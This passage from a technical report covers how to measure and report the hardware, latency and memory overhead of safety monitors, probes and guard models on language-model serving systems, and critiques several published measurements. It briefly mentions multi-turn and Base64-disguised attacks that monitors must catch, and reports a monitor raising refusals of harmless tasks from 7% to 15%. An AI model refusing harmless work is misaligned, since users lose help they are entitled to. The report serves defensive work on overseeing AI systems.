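An AUROC of zero means GradNorm scored the inverted images as more familiar than the normal ones. A system that had to handle both problems might need two detectors, and the frame budget would have to cover the worst case of each.

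Better training can sometimes help a detector catch more errors without adding to its running time. Detectors usually learn what is normal from all of the host's training images, including those the host misclassifies. When Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting one simple detector, the average fraction of errors it caught rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, while the fraction of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

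## Measuring overhead on real hardware

In the illustrative deployment, the streaming classifier adds an estimated 11.4% to the host's computation, so the service would lose about 10% of its throughput if arithmetic is the limit. It could lose 35% if memory is the limit. A test on the real machines shows which limit the service reaches first and whether the estimates left something out.

Engineers should write down their predictions before the test starts, because once they have measured a loss of, say, 22%, they can easily adjust either estimate to fit.

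### Setting up a fair comparison

The monitored and unmonitored services need to use the same accelerators, drivers, serving engine and numerical precision. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) applies a similar checklist to published studies. For example, it credits one study with implementing all the compared methods on vLLM and documenting the settings.

The unmonitored service also needs as much tuning as the monitored one. If an engineer finds a better batch limit while setting up the monitor and applies it only to the monitored service, the gain will hide some of the overhead. *Benchmarking Crimes*, a reviewer's list of misleading practices in systems papers, includes this kind of improper baseline. If the monitor runs on the host's accelerators, the monitored service should still have less memory for the host's cache, because the monitor takes some of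 that memory in production too.

The best workload is a sample of the service's own traffic. Sampling whole requests preserves the relationship between prompt length and output length, which would be lost if the test used separate averages. The sample also has to be large enough to avoid repeats. If a test sends the same 100 prompts repeatedly, prompt caching lets the host skip most of its prefill, and the measured overhead no longer matches that of real traffic.

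The share of harmful requests in the test should be realistic because it affects how often a cascade runs its second stage. At a share of 0.1%, 10,000 requests contain only about ten harmful ones, so an engineer can measure the extra work for harmful requests in a separate test with many more, then weight the result by the real share. Delay measurements still need the realistic mix, since a burst of escalations slows other requests.

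Every version of the service should generate the same number of tokens for a given request. Otherwise, random differences in answer length can be larger than the overhead. If answers average 500 tokens with a standard deviation of 400, the average over 1,000 answers has a standard error of about 13 tokens, or 2.5%, which is enough to hide a 1% overhead. Most serving engines can ignore the host model's end-of-text signal and stop at a set length, so the test can reuse the lengths of the recorded answers.

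In tests with fixed answer lengths, the monitor should record its verdicts without acting on them. A second test can then measure how much work its decisions add or save by letting answers run to their natural length and allowing the monitor to block or regenerate them.

### Three arms in random order

Comparing a service with and without its monitor gives the total overhead but not its cause. A third version, or *arm*, helps separate the causes. It loads the monitor's weights and reserves its memory but scores nothing. For a probe, this arm should also collect activations, because collecting them can take far longer than scoring them.

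Blum and colleagues' tests of sparse autoencoders show how useful the idle arm can be. Switching off the autoencoders' computation gave a 12% gain, and freeing their memory gave a 20% gain. If these gains multiply, the total overhead was about 34%, and most of it came from memory. Without the idle arm, an engineer would know only the total and might spend weeks speeding up the computation, which contributed less.

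The engineer should restart the server before each run and let it warm up. The first requests are slow because the server is still compiling code, recording sequences of operations and filling its caches. The engineer should keep only the measurements taken after throughput becomes steady.

A presentation at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, describes an unreliable test of a tracing library's overhead on a Java web application. The test used five simulated users, 20 seconds of warm-up and 15 seconds of measurement. Its results varied widely between runs, and many of the differences it reported weren't real.

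The order of the runs matters too. If all the monitor-off runs are in the morning and all the monitor-on runs are in the afternoon, a rise in room temperature that slows the processors will look like overhead from the monitor. Doing the runs in blocks of three, one per arm in random order, spreads such changes across the arms.

### Raising the request rate

The test should start with light traffic and raise the request rate until the service can't keep up. The table gives invented results for the p99 time to first token.

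| Requests per second | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 s | 0.31 s |
| 4 | 0.34 s | 0.36 s |
| 6 | 0.45 s | 0.55 s |
| 7 | 0.62 s | 1.10 s |
| 8 | 0.98 s | Keeps growing |
| 9 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Throughput at a fixed delay limit is a better basis for planning than the delay at a single, light load. At two requests per second, the monitor seems to add only 3% to the delay. But if the operator allows a p99 delay of one second, the service can handle 8 requests per second without the monitor and about 6.8 with it, so the operator would need about 18% more hardware to serve the same traffic.

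The software that generates the traffic should send requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. Many tests instead keep a fixed number of requests in progress and send a new one only when another finishes. A slower server then receives fewer requests, so the queue that real users would experience never forms.

The results should include the median (p50) and p99 of both time to first token and inter-token latency. Some studies report *normalised latency*, which is end-to-end latency divided by the number of output tokens. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* warns that this metric can hide long scheduling delays. A two-second wait in the queue adds only 4 milliseconds per token to the normalised latency of a 500-token answer.

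Peak memory is easy to measure in a simple script. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on a 3-billion-parameter host with separate guard models that screened the prompt first. The versions with probes peaked at 6.5 to 7.0 GB, and those with guard models at 8.0 to 22.8 GB. On a production engine, the same measurement may show no difference, because engines such as vLLM reserve most of the accelerator's memory at startup and give the unused part to the cache. The engineer should therefore also record how many tokens the cache can hold in each configuration.

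A power meter on the whole server measures energy better than the accelerators' own counters, which miss the main processor and the fans. The engineer can divide the energy used during a run by the number of completed requests and compare the result between arms at the same request rate. A monitor on separate hardware needs its own meter, since an accelerator draws power even while it waits for work.

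### How many runs a small overhead needs

Two runs of the same service rarely give exactly the same result, so a small overhead can disappear in the variation. The number of runs needed to detect it is

runs per arm = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ / δ)²

σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ the overhead to detect, both as percentages of the average. The other two numbers set the risk of error. With z₁ = 1.96, a monitor that adds nothing has a 5% chance of seeming to have an effect (5% significance). With z₂ = 0.84, the test detects a real overhead of size δ 80% of the time (80% power).

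If runs vary by 2% and the engineer wants to detect a 1% overhead, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 2², or about 63 runs per arm.

| Variation between runs | To detect 0.5% | To detect 1% | To detect 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| 2% | 252 | 63 | 16 |
| 5% | 1,570 | 393 | 99 |

The formula is slightly optimistic when it gives a small number, so an engineer should add two or three runs to the smallest values.

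A run here means a fresh start of the server, not a request. The thousands of requests in one run share the same temperature, memory layout and compiled code, so averaging over them doesn't remove differences between starts. At ten minutes each, 63 runs per arm would take 21 hours for two arms and 31.5 for three. Testing every request rate with that many runs would take weeks. An engineer can instead test each rate with a few runs, then do many runs at one or two rates near the delay limit.

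*Pairing* reduces the number of runs. The engineer sends the same requests, with the same timing, to the same machine in two consecutive runs, one with the monitor and one without, and analyses the difference. Anything that affects both runs equally cancels out:

pairs = 2 × (1 − r) × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ / δ)²

Here r is the correlation between the two runs in a pair. At r = 0.8, pairing reduces the 63 runs per arm to 13 pairs, or about 15 with the small-sample correction. If r is zero, pairing saves nothing. A pilot test with about ten pairs gives a rough estimate of r.

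Pairing matters even more when each measurement is a single answer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) timed 50 answers from a 7-billion-parameter host, which averaged 4.33 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.58. Four detectors that read the host's activations added 1 to 7 milliseconds. Without pairing, an engineer would need about 118,000 answers per arm to detect even the 7-millisecond difference.

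The paper's totals are close to the average generation time plus each detector's separately measured running time, so they probably share one set of generation times. Adding known parts this way is reasonable, but it can't show whether a detector slows the host. If the shared generation times already include collecting the activations, that work isn't counted as overhead.

*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports even smaller differences for a probe under load. With prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024, the probe increased inter-token latency by 0.18% with one request in progress and by 0.45% with 32. If runs varied by 2%, detecting the 0.45% increase would take about 310 runs per arm. If they varied by only 0.2%, a few would be enough. The report concludes that the overhead doesn't grow with the number of simultaneous requests, but the rise from 0.18% to 0.45% could be real growth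 or noise, depending on how much the runs varied.

Before testing the monitor, an engineer can compare two sets of runs with the monitor off. The true difference is zero, so a test that often shows an overhead here is unreliable. This check would have exposed the problem in the FOSDEM example.

A test that finds no significant overhead doesn't prove there is none. Hoefler and Belli (2015), in *Scientific Benchmarking of Parallel Computing Systems*, recommend confidence intervals for results that vary between runs. With 63 runs per arm and 2% variation between runs, the 95% interval is about ±0.7 percentage points. If the measured overhead is 0.2%, the interval runs from −0.5% to 0.9%, which supports a claim that the overhead is below 1% but not that it is zero.

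The confidence interval should be for the overhead itself, which is a ratio of two uncertain averages. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, found that 65 of 122 recent papers on programming languages and computer systems measured a performance change as a ratio of execution times, but almost none mentioned the uncertainty in that ratio. With paired runs, the engineer can take the logarithm of each pair's ratio, compute the average and its confidence interval, and exponentiate the results to get back to a ratio.

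Timing data often have long tails or two peaks, so formulas that assume a bell curve can give inaccurate results. *Bootstrapping* avoids that assumption. The engineer repeatedly draws a random set of runs from the recorded ones, with replacement, and recalculates the overhead each time. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

Estimating p99 latency takes far more data than estimating an average. In a run of 1,000 requests, only ten are slower than the p99, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about the 98.4th to the 99.6th percentile of the measured latencies. With 10,000 requests, the interval narrows to between the 98.8th and the 99.2nd. Both ranges assume that requests are independent, but slow requests on a busy server come in clusters, so the real uncertainty is greater.

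### Explaining a gap between estimate and measurement

A measured overhead can be many times the estimate even when neither is wrong. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) timed linear probes that read every layer of six host models.

| Host | Numbers the probe reads | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59,392 | 0.38 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 135,168 | 0.35 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 332,800 | 0.57 ms |
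| Llama 3.3 70B | 663,552 | 0.69 ms |

The measured time for the largest probe is more than 200,000 times the 3 nanoseconds estimated earlier for the arithmetic of a probe this size. The largest probe reads 11 times as many numbers as the smallest but takes less than twice as long, which suggests that most of the time goes to work that doesn't depend on the probe's size. The ratio of 760,000 that Guan and colleagues calculated between a text monitor and a probe is therefore a poor guide to their relative running times.

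The paper compares these times with a typical prefill of 10 to 100 milliseconds and reports an overhead below 1%, but 0.38 milliseconds is almost 4% of a 10-millisecond prefill. The overhead is more likely to be below 1% of the time taken to generate the whole answer, because the probe runs only once per prompt.

Comparing the three arms helps narrow down the cause of a slowdown. If the idle arm is already much slower than the monitor-off arm, the likely causes are less memory for the cache, copying activations, or an engine feature that the monitor disables. If the slowdown appears only when scoring starts, the host may be waiting for the monitor's result. A profiler, a tool that records what the processor does at each moment, can confirm the cause.

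A measured overhead below the estimate also needs an explanation. The monitor may use arithmetic units that the host leaves idle during decode, in which case the measurement is right for that load. Or the monitor may be skipping part of the text, for example because its input limit cuts off long conversations.

### The DART measurement

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, present a probe-style monitor called DART. It is designed for attacks that spread a harmful task over several requests, each acceptable in isolation. After each new message or tool result, DART measures how far the agent's activations at one layer have moved, since the start of the conversation, in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour:

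score = (current activations − starting activations) · u

where u is the learned direction. If the score passes a threshold, DART adds a reminder to the conversation before the agent acts. On one set of attacks, this reduced the average success rate from 84% to 25% across six models, with alarms in 12% of harmless conversations.

The DART measurements used an Apple M3 Ultra, a consumer desktop machine, with model weights stored in 8 bits. Every agent step generated 256 tokens so that different models did the same amount of work. Each check added 0.14 to 0.56 seconds, depending on the model. A step took 3.9 seconds with Qwen3-8B, so the overhead for that model was between 4% and 14%.

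Nearly all of the added time came from obtaining the activations, because every check processed the whole conversation again in a separate prefill with its own key-value cache. Computing the score took only about 0.02 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues call their figures a ceiling because a version built into the serving engine could use activations that the agent has already computed.

The 2N rule provides a check on the reported times of 0.14 to 0.56 seconds. If the machine can perform 30 trillion FLOP per second, which is probably generous, it could process roughly 260 to 1,050 tokens in that time with an 8-billion-parameter model. But the conversations reached a few thousand tokens by the final turn.

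This is probably because the reported time is a median over all checks, and many checks come early in a conversation, when there is little text to process. If three checks process 200, 600 and 3,000 tokens, the median is 600 tokens but the average is 1,267. An operator planning capacity needs the average, because the machine has to process all the tokens.

For the same reason, the ceiling doesn't apply to longer conversations. Coding agents often work with 50,000 tokens of text. At 30 trillion FLOP per second, a fresh prefill of that length with the 8-billion-parameter model would take at least 27 seconds, about seven times as long as the agent's own step.

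Heavy traffic could also push the overhead above the ceiling. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, of which 200 are new. The agent reads the new tokens and writes 256 more, while the check processes all 1,000, so the check adds about 219% to the agent's computation. On the test machine it would add only about 14% to the time, because writing one answer at a time leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. A busy server uses those units for other users' requests, so the overhead there could fall anywhere between the two figures.

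A version inside the serving engine should be much faster, but 0.02 milliseconds is too optimistic because it excludes the time needed to collect the activations. SingProbe offers a better estimate. When it also processed the prompt, as DART would have to, it increased time to first token by 0.86% to 2.25% under load.

| | DART test | Production measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One consumer desktop machine | The accelerators that run the service |
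| Weights | 8 bits | The precision used in production |
| Source of activations | Fresh prefill for every check | The agent's own run |
| Agent step | Always 256 tokens | Recorded lengths, including short tool calls |
| Traffic | Single steps | Request rates up to saturation |
| Result | Median time per check | p50, p99 and throughput at a delay limit |

The percentage overhead depends heavily on the length of the agent step. At the measured speed, Qwen3-8B would write a 50-token tool call in about 0.76 seconds, so a check that took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds would add 18% to 73% to that time.

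A production test should also let the monitor act. DART's reminder quotes the suspicious text, which makes the conversation longer, and an unnecessary reminder can lead the agent to refuse a harmless task. On the same set of conversations, DART increased the share of harmless ones that ended in a refusal from 7% to 15%. The time per check doesn't include the work of users who try again after a refusal.

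The paper also estimates the running time of a defence that simulates the agent's possible next actions. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter model generated and judged three possible futures, which took about 6.7 seconds on the same machine, an overhead of 172%. The researchers couldn't obtain the original defence's models, so they compared only running time. The gap between DART and the simulation would remain under most of the changes in the table, although very long conversations could close it if DART still needed a fresh prefill.

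### Errors and how they appear in the data

Many measurement errors leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Error | What the data show | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at batch size one | The percentage changes sharply as more requests run together | Test at production batch sizes |
| Leaving the hardware unsaturated | Throughput equals the request rate in every arm | Raise the rate until the delay limit fails |
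| Leaving out the monitor's accelerator | The host's throughput and delay barely change | Count all accelerators and their energy |
| Counting blocked requests as fast ones | A cluster of very short response times appears | Compare only requests that receive an answer |
| Including compilation time | The overhead falls as the test gets longer | Discard the warm-up period |

Measuring at batch size one can understate or overstate a monitor's overhead. It understates the overhead of monitors that do a lot of arithmetic, such as DART with its fresh prefill, because the host isn't using the arithmetic units fully. It can overstate the overhead of a monitor that adds a small fixed delay. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a change to a language model that also requires moving activations inside vLLM. At batch size one on an H100, the change added 0.11 milliseconds to a step of 4.67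 milliseconds and reduced throughput by 2.3%. If the added time stayed the same while a larger batch doubled the step time, the loss would fall to about 1.2%. The loss could also rise, because a larger batch has more activations to move.

Blocked requests can make a monitor appear to speed up the service. In the illustrative deployment, a complete answer takes 5.9 seconds, and checking the prompt first adds 32 milliseconds. If the monitor blocks 2% of requests, those finish in 32 milliseconds, and the average over all requests falls by 1.5% to about 5.81 seconds, even though everyone who receives an answer waits longer. Throughput measured in completed requests is misleading for the same reason, but the error can be detected from the drop in output tokens per request.

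Compilation has a larger effect on short tests. If the monitor takes one minute to compile and the rest of the run takes ten, compilation adds 10% to the measured time. If the rest takes 100 minutes, it adds 1%. An operator who restarts servers many times a day may still want to know how long compilation takes, but should record it as start-up time.

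## Reporting overhead fairly in a benchmark

A carefully measured overhead can still mislead readers. Suppose one monitor has a reported overhead of 5% on a host with 400 billion parameters, and another has a reported overhead of 12% on a host with 32 billion. On the illustrative 70-billion-parameter host, processing the same text, the first monitor would add about 29% to the computation and the second about 5.5%.

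### What a comparison needs

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Host model, with its active parameters | The same monitor can have a tiny or a huge percentage |
| Denominator, and what the cost includes | Readers may mistake a share, or a saving over an older monitor, for overhead |
| Hardware, precision and serving software | Times for one guard model can differ many times over |
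| Length of the text and share of harmful requests | Short texts hide long prefills, and test sets full of attacks inflate escalations |
| Load | Almost any monitor looks cheap on an idle server |
| Absolute cost as well as a percentage | Nobody can convert the result to another host |
| Median and p99 delay | An average can hide a slow second stage |
| Memory, fixed and per request | A monitor with little arithmetic can still displace requests |
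| Detection rate at a stated false-positive rate | A monitor can be cheap because it catches little |

The last row matters because anyone can reduce a monitor's overhead by running it on less traffic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges at an overhead of 11.4%. If the operator runs it on a random half of the traffic, it catches 45% at an overhead of 5.7%, with half as many false alarms. A new monitor that catches 50% at 5% is therefore only slightly better than the old one run on half the traffic.

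One fair method is to set every monitor's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on harmless examples not used in training, then compare overhead and detection rate. This requires many harmless examples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a set of 1,000 would produce one false alarm on average, so the threshold would depend largely on chance. If the monitors still differ in both overhead and detection rate, a *cost-quality curve* shows the detection rate achieved at each level of overhead.

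### Converting a percentage to another host

A percentage can't be carried from one host to another because the host's own computation is in the denominator. For an external classifier that reads the same text in both services, the conversion is

overhead on host B = overhead on host A × (active parameters of A / active parameters of B)

The reader first has to convert a published share to an overhead. If the services have different traffic, the reader also needs to recalculate how many tokens each model processes. The table applies the formula to Qwen3Guard, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor that Guan and colleagues ran on a 32-billion-parameter host.

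| Host | Active parameters | Overhead of the same monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, the original host | 32 billion | 12% |
| Illustrative host | 70 billion | 5.5% |
| Hypothetical large host | 400 billion | 1.0% |

The formula doesn't work for probes, because a probe's size depends on the host's width. For a new host, an engineer has to recalculate the probe's overhead from the host's dimensions and retrain the probe, so the old detection rate no longer applies. The formula also covers only computation. An external monitor's running time and memory use stay the same on the same hardware with the same text, but the delay users see and the number of requests that fit in memory depend on the new host.

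### AdaptiveGuard's 25-fold and 110-fold speedups

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard for services such as a toll-road company's customer assistant. They report that it runs 25 times as fast as the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 110 times as fast as the 8-billion-parameter version.

| | AdaptiveGuard | Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters relative to AdaptiveGuard | 1 | 7 | 58 |
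| Time to check a prompt | 0.01 s | 0.25 s | 1.10 s |
| Time for one training update | 0.60 s | 1.06 s | 2.04 s |
| Memory | 1.3 GB | 4.0 GB | 27.1 GB |

Rounding makes these ratios imprecise. A time reported as 0.01 seconds could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the first speedup could be from 16-fold to 51-fold, and the second from 73-fold to 221-fold.

Both reported speedups are larger than the differences in model size. One likely reason is that Llama Guard normally reads a list of forbidden categories with each prompt and writes its verdict as text, while AdaptiveGuard produces a score in a single pass. Slow software could be another reason. The paper doesn't give the hardware, batch size or load for these timings, and mentions an RTX 3090 only for training. *Harmful Intent*, discussed earlier, timed guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 50 to 90 milliseconds on an RTX 3090.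 AdaptiveGuard, at 10 milliseconds, would be 5 to 9 times faster than those models. This is only a rough check because the two papers used different prompts and methods, but it suggests that a better-tuned baseline could remove much of the 110-fold gap.

The memory row is hard to use for planning a service. The table is titled as memory during training, but according to the text it covers both training and testing. The 27.1 GB configuration would not fit on an RTX 3090, which has 24 GB.

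The speedups also leave out AdaptiveGuard's updates. When it flags a prompt as unfamiliar, it trains on that prompt, which takes 60 times as long as a check. The reported precision and recall imply it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, updates would add an average of 0.02 seconds per ordinary prompt, twice the time of the check. If the Llama Guard models received the same updates, AdaptiveGuard's speedups would fall to about 9-fold and 38-fold. Updates can run after the user has the answer, so they add computation without necessarily adding delay.

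On ordinary prompts, AdaptiveGuard had a median F1 score of 85% after its updates, compared with 80% for the larger Llama Guard. AdaptiveGuard had an advantage because Yang and colleagues trained it on the training portion of Aegis, the dataset that also supplied the test prompts. They gave Llama Guard no additional training apart from the updates. Training all three models on the same examples would separate the effect of size from the effect of the training data.

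The false-positive rate also can't be determined from the F1 scores. The test set has 640 unsafe prompts and only 314 safe ones, so a monitor that flagged everything would have an F1 of 80% for the unsafe class. If the paper reports F1 for that class, monitors with very different false-positive rates could all score 85%.

| Unsafe prompts detected | Safe prompts flagged, if F1 is 85% |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3% |
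| 85% | 31% |
| 95% | 58% |

A customer-service assistant receives mostly harmless questions. It could probably use the first of these monitors but not the last.

AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates to reach its best detection rate on new attacks, compared with four for Llama Guard. When one copy of the model learned ten kinds of attack in sequence, it blocked every held-out example of each kind right after training on it. But the held-out attacks used the same disguises as the training examples, such as Base64 encoding, and the attack tests contained no harmless messages in those disguises, so a monitor could score 100% on the Base64 attacks by blocking everything in Base64. There is some reason to suspect this kind of shortcut, because when the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small set, the monitor blocked every attack but its F1 on ordinary prompts fell to 80%,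 the score for flagging everything.

Text length also limits the result. The training prompts were under 100 characters, and the training setup cut inputs off at 512 tokens. GPT-2, the model behind AdaptiveGuard, can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once, so AdaptiveGuard would have to split the illustrative deployment's 1,500-token exchanges.

The results suggest that a small monitor trained for one kind of traffic can check short prompts much faster than a general guard model, and may detect about as much on that traffic. They don't establish a 25-fold or 110-fold saving at equal quality. The saving for the whole service can also be small. If each monitor read only the prompts in the illustrative deployment, the overhead would be about 0.1% for AdaptiveGuard, 1.0% for the 1-billion-parameter guard and 7.6% for the 8-billion-parameter guard. Replacing the 1-billion-parameter guard with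 AdaptiveGuard would therefore save less than 1% of the host's computation, even with a 25-fold speedup.

### What the IETF drafts ask for

The most detailed public rules for benchmarking monitored language models are in a set of Internet-Drafts from 2026. Gaikwad (2026), in *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems*, separates four things that a test might measure:

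| Profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model engine | The software that runs the host model |
| AI gateway | Login, routing, caching and rate limits |
| AI firewall | Inspection of prompts and answers |
| Compound system | A whole task, including searches and tool use |

In this report's terms, the AI firewall is the monitor. The separation prevents the common mistake of reporting a monitor's speed in output tokens per second. The host generates those tokens, so the figure mostly measures the host. Gaikwad's terminology draft also requires testers to state the boundary of their measurement and not to directly compare figures from different boundaries.

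For a firewall, the profiles draft requires detection, false-positive and refusal rates, as well as an *over-defence rate*, which is how often it blocks harmless prompts that contain suspicious words, such as a question about how to kill a process in Linux. The delay for requests that pass has to be reported separately from the delay for blocked requests. In the draft's example, a simple pattern match blocks a request in 3 milliseconds, while a deeper analysis takes 67. A single average would depend on how many requests of each kind the test included.

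*Benchmarking Methodology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes a test of monitoring overhead. The tester runs the service with no filtering, input filtering only, output filtering only, and both, at 25%, 50% and 75% of capacity. The draft illustrates the reporting format with made-up results.

| Configuration | Median time to first token | Median time for the whole answer | Maximum throughput |
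|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 98 ms | 4.2 s | 2,867 tokens/s |
| Input filter | 112 ms | 4.3 s | 2,756 tokens/s |
| Output filter | 101 ms | 4.8 s | 2,412 tokens/s |
| Both | 118 ms | 5.0 s | 2,289 tokens/s |

Separate runs show how much delay each filter causes. The profiles draft recommends the same approach for a chain of components. The tester measures each component with the engine, adds up the differences from the engine alone, and compares the total with a measurement of the full chain. A mismatch means the components affect one another, for example because a slow monitor makes requests pile up at the gateway.

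The terminology draft defines guardrail overhead only as added delay, so a classifier that runs in parallel on its own accelerator could have zero overhead while adding 11.4% to the computation. The firewall profile doesn't require figures for the monitor's computation or memory either. It also lists the false-positive rate as a metric to measure with adversarial traffic, although its own definition of that rate requires harmless traffic.

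The methodology draft defines five standard workloads, but not all of them suit monitors. Two consist of random tokens, which are fine for timing a host, but a cascade might escalate nearly all of this text or none of it. The conversation workload is a better choice, and the draft recommends it for the overhead test. Its median prompt is 156 tokens long and its median answer is 234. The overhead test uses only harmless content, so testers need a separate measurement of the extra work that attacks cause.

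Traffic generation also needs care. The profiles draft describes chatbot traffic as a fixed set of users who wait for each answer, think and then reply. This is realistic but can hide queues, as noted earlier. The methodology draft avoids this in its throughput-latency test by requiring requests to arrive independently of the answers.

None of these documents is a standard. The IETF's tracker lists Gaikwad's profiles draft as an active individual submission with no publication stream. The draft was last updated on 9 August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. According to slides from the 125th IETF meeting, the work has no working-group affiliation or IETF endorsement. The IETF group that handles such tests listed three active drafts on its *Benchmarking Methodology (bmwg)* page in August 2026, none of them about language models.

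Related drafts are at an equally early stage. *Benchmarking Workload Profiles for Large Language Model Serving* (Mondal and Gaikwad, 2026) sorts production traffic into six groups, including interactive streaming, long prompts, long answers and chains of several steps. That version expires on 12 October 2026. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection in Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes terms for the accuracy and speed of systems that detect faults in a model's output.

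### MLPerf and throughput within a delay limit

MLPerf Inference, a benchmark series run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has an established way to combine speed, delay and quality. In its server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the score is the highest request rate at which the system meets its delay limits. For language models, the limits apply to the 99th percentile of both time to first token and time per output token.

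In the round published in April 2025, the limits for Llama 2 70B were 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds. A stricter interactive version had limits of 450 and 40 milliseconds. The limits depend on the model and can change between rounds, so a score needs to be reported with its round number.

Entries in the main division also have to reach a set fraction of a reference model's accuracy, such as 99%. This stops a company from winning with a faster but worse version of the model. A benchmark for monitors could likewise require a minimum detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, then compare how much throughput remains with each monitor running.

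The choice of delay limit can change which monitor looks best. In the illustrative deployment, holding back ten-token chunks delays the first text by about 110 milliseconds, which is 5.5% of a 2-second limit but 24% of a 450-millisecond one. A monitor that holds back the whole answer for 5.9 seconds would exceed both limits even on an idle server.

### What papers on guard models report

Many papers on monitors now report some kind of cost, but they count different things.

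| Source | Cost figure |
|---|---|
| *BabelSafe* | Average time per sample on one A100 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Time per prompt in one large batch |
| *Protect* | Median time to the verdict |
| *Reflex-Guard* | Median, mean and p99 time for 100 prompts on a T4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Time per prompt and memory, without the hardware for the timings |
| Guan and colleagues | Calculated FLOP per interaction |
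| Cunningham and colleagues | Computation relative to an older monitor |
| OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss-safeguard | No latency figure |

These examples probably make the field look better at reporting cost than it is, because a search for cost figures finds the papers that report them. Even so, the figures aren't comparable enough to rank the eight monitors or sets of monitors by cost. Guan and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison, because they ran six monitors on the same responses and reported both error rates and absolute computation. Timing those six monitors on one server would add the missing latency figures.

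### One number, a curve or several workloads

The best argument for defining a single headline number is that people will quote one anyway. If a benchmark doesn't define it, developers can choose the most flattering denominator, and readers can't easily tell. As MLPerf shows, one number can be meaningful when the rules fix everything else. For a monitor, that number could be the extra hardware needed to serve the same traffic within the same delay limit, at a fixed false-positive rate and a minimum detection rate. It would still apply to only one host and one kind of traffic.

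A cost-quality curve lets a benchmark report results without deciding how much detection is enough. A children's education service and an internal coding tool might reasonably choose different points on it. The curve can also show that a low-overhead monitor is the best choice for a small budget but a poor one for a large budget. But each point needs its own error estimate, and with small test sets the uncertainty can be larger than the differences between monitors, as it was for most points on Google DeepMind's curve.

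Testing on several fixed workloads is useful because the ranking of monitors by overhead can change with the traffic. Suppose monitor A has 8 billion parameters and reads a 700-token policy with every exchange, while monitor B has 12 billion parameters and reads no policy. The table shows their estimated overhead on the illustrative host, ignoring attention and assuming the policy is not cached.

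| Workload | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Median conversation, 390 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| Average long document and answer, 20,736 tokens | 12% | 17% |

A single average over both workloads would hide that each monitor has lower overhead on one of them. But every extra workload requires more testing, and developers can tune their systems to the benchmark's fixed workloads.

For most purposes, overhead is best reported on a small set of fixed workloads, so that readers can pick the one closest to their own service. Measuring each workload at two or three thresholds would give a rough curve of overhead against false-positive rate. A headline number is then safe to quote if its workload and false-positive rate are given with it. A curve without a stated workload is less useful, because readers can't tell whether the overhead applies to short chats or long documents.

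### A filled-in template

The template below is for the illustrative deployment. Both the deployment and the measured entries are invented, and the delay and throughput figures come from the earlier example of raising the request rate.

| Setup | Entry |
|---|---|
| Host | 70 billion parameters, dense, 16-bit weights |
| Monitor | 8-billion-parameter exchange classifier with 16-bit weights and its own cache |
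| When text reaches the user | Immediately, while the monitor checks the stream |
| Hardware | Four 80 GB accelerators, shared by both models |
| Baseline | Same host and settings, with no monitor or safety prompt |
| Costs included | Checks, and repeated answers after false alarms |
| Costs left out | Training and human review |
| Workload | Average of 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens, 0.1% harmful |
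| Load | Scheduled requests, at rising rates |
| Delay limit | p99 time to first token of 1 second |

| Result | Host alone | With monitor | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per request | 210 trillion FLOP | 234 trillion FLOP | +11.4% | **Estimated** |
| Repeated answers, average per request | None | 0.5 trillion FLOP | +0.2% | **Estimated** |
| Model weights | 140 GB | 156 GB | +16 GB | **Estimated** |
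| Cache per request | 0.49 GB | 0.69 GB | +0.20 GB | **Estimated** |
| Requests that fit in memory | 366 | 238 | −35% | **Estimated** |
| p99 time to first token, 2 requests/s | 0.30 s | 0.31 s | +3% | Measured |
| p99 time to first token, 6 requests/s | 0.45 s | 0.55 s | +22% | Measured |
| Requests/s within the delay limit | 8 | 6.8 | −15% (14% to 16%) | Measured |
| Hardware for the same traffic | 100% | 118% | +18% | Calculated from measurements |
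| Harmless exchanges flagged | | 20 of 10,000 | 0.2% (0.12% to 0.31%) | Measured |
| Harmful exchanges detected | | 920 of 1,000 | 92% (90% to 94%) | Measured |
| p99 inter-token latency | | | | Not yet measured |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The detection test uses a separate set of 1,000 harmful exchanges. Leaving a row empty when measurements are missing is better than omitting it, because a reader might take the omission to mean that the monitor has no effect on inter-token latency.

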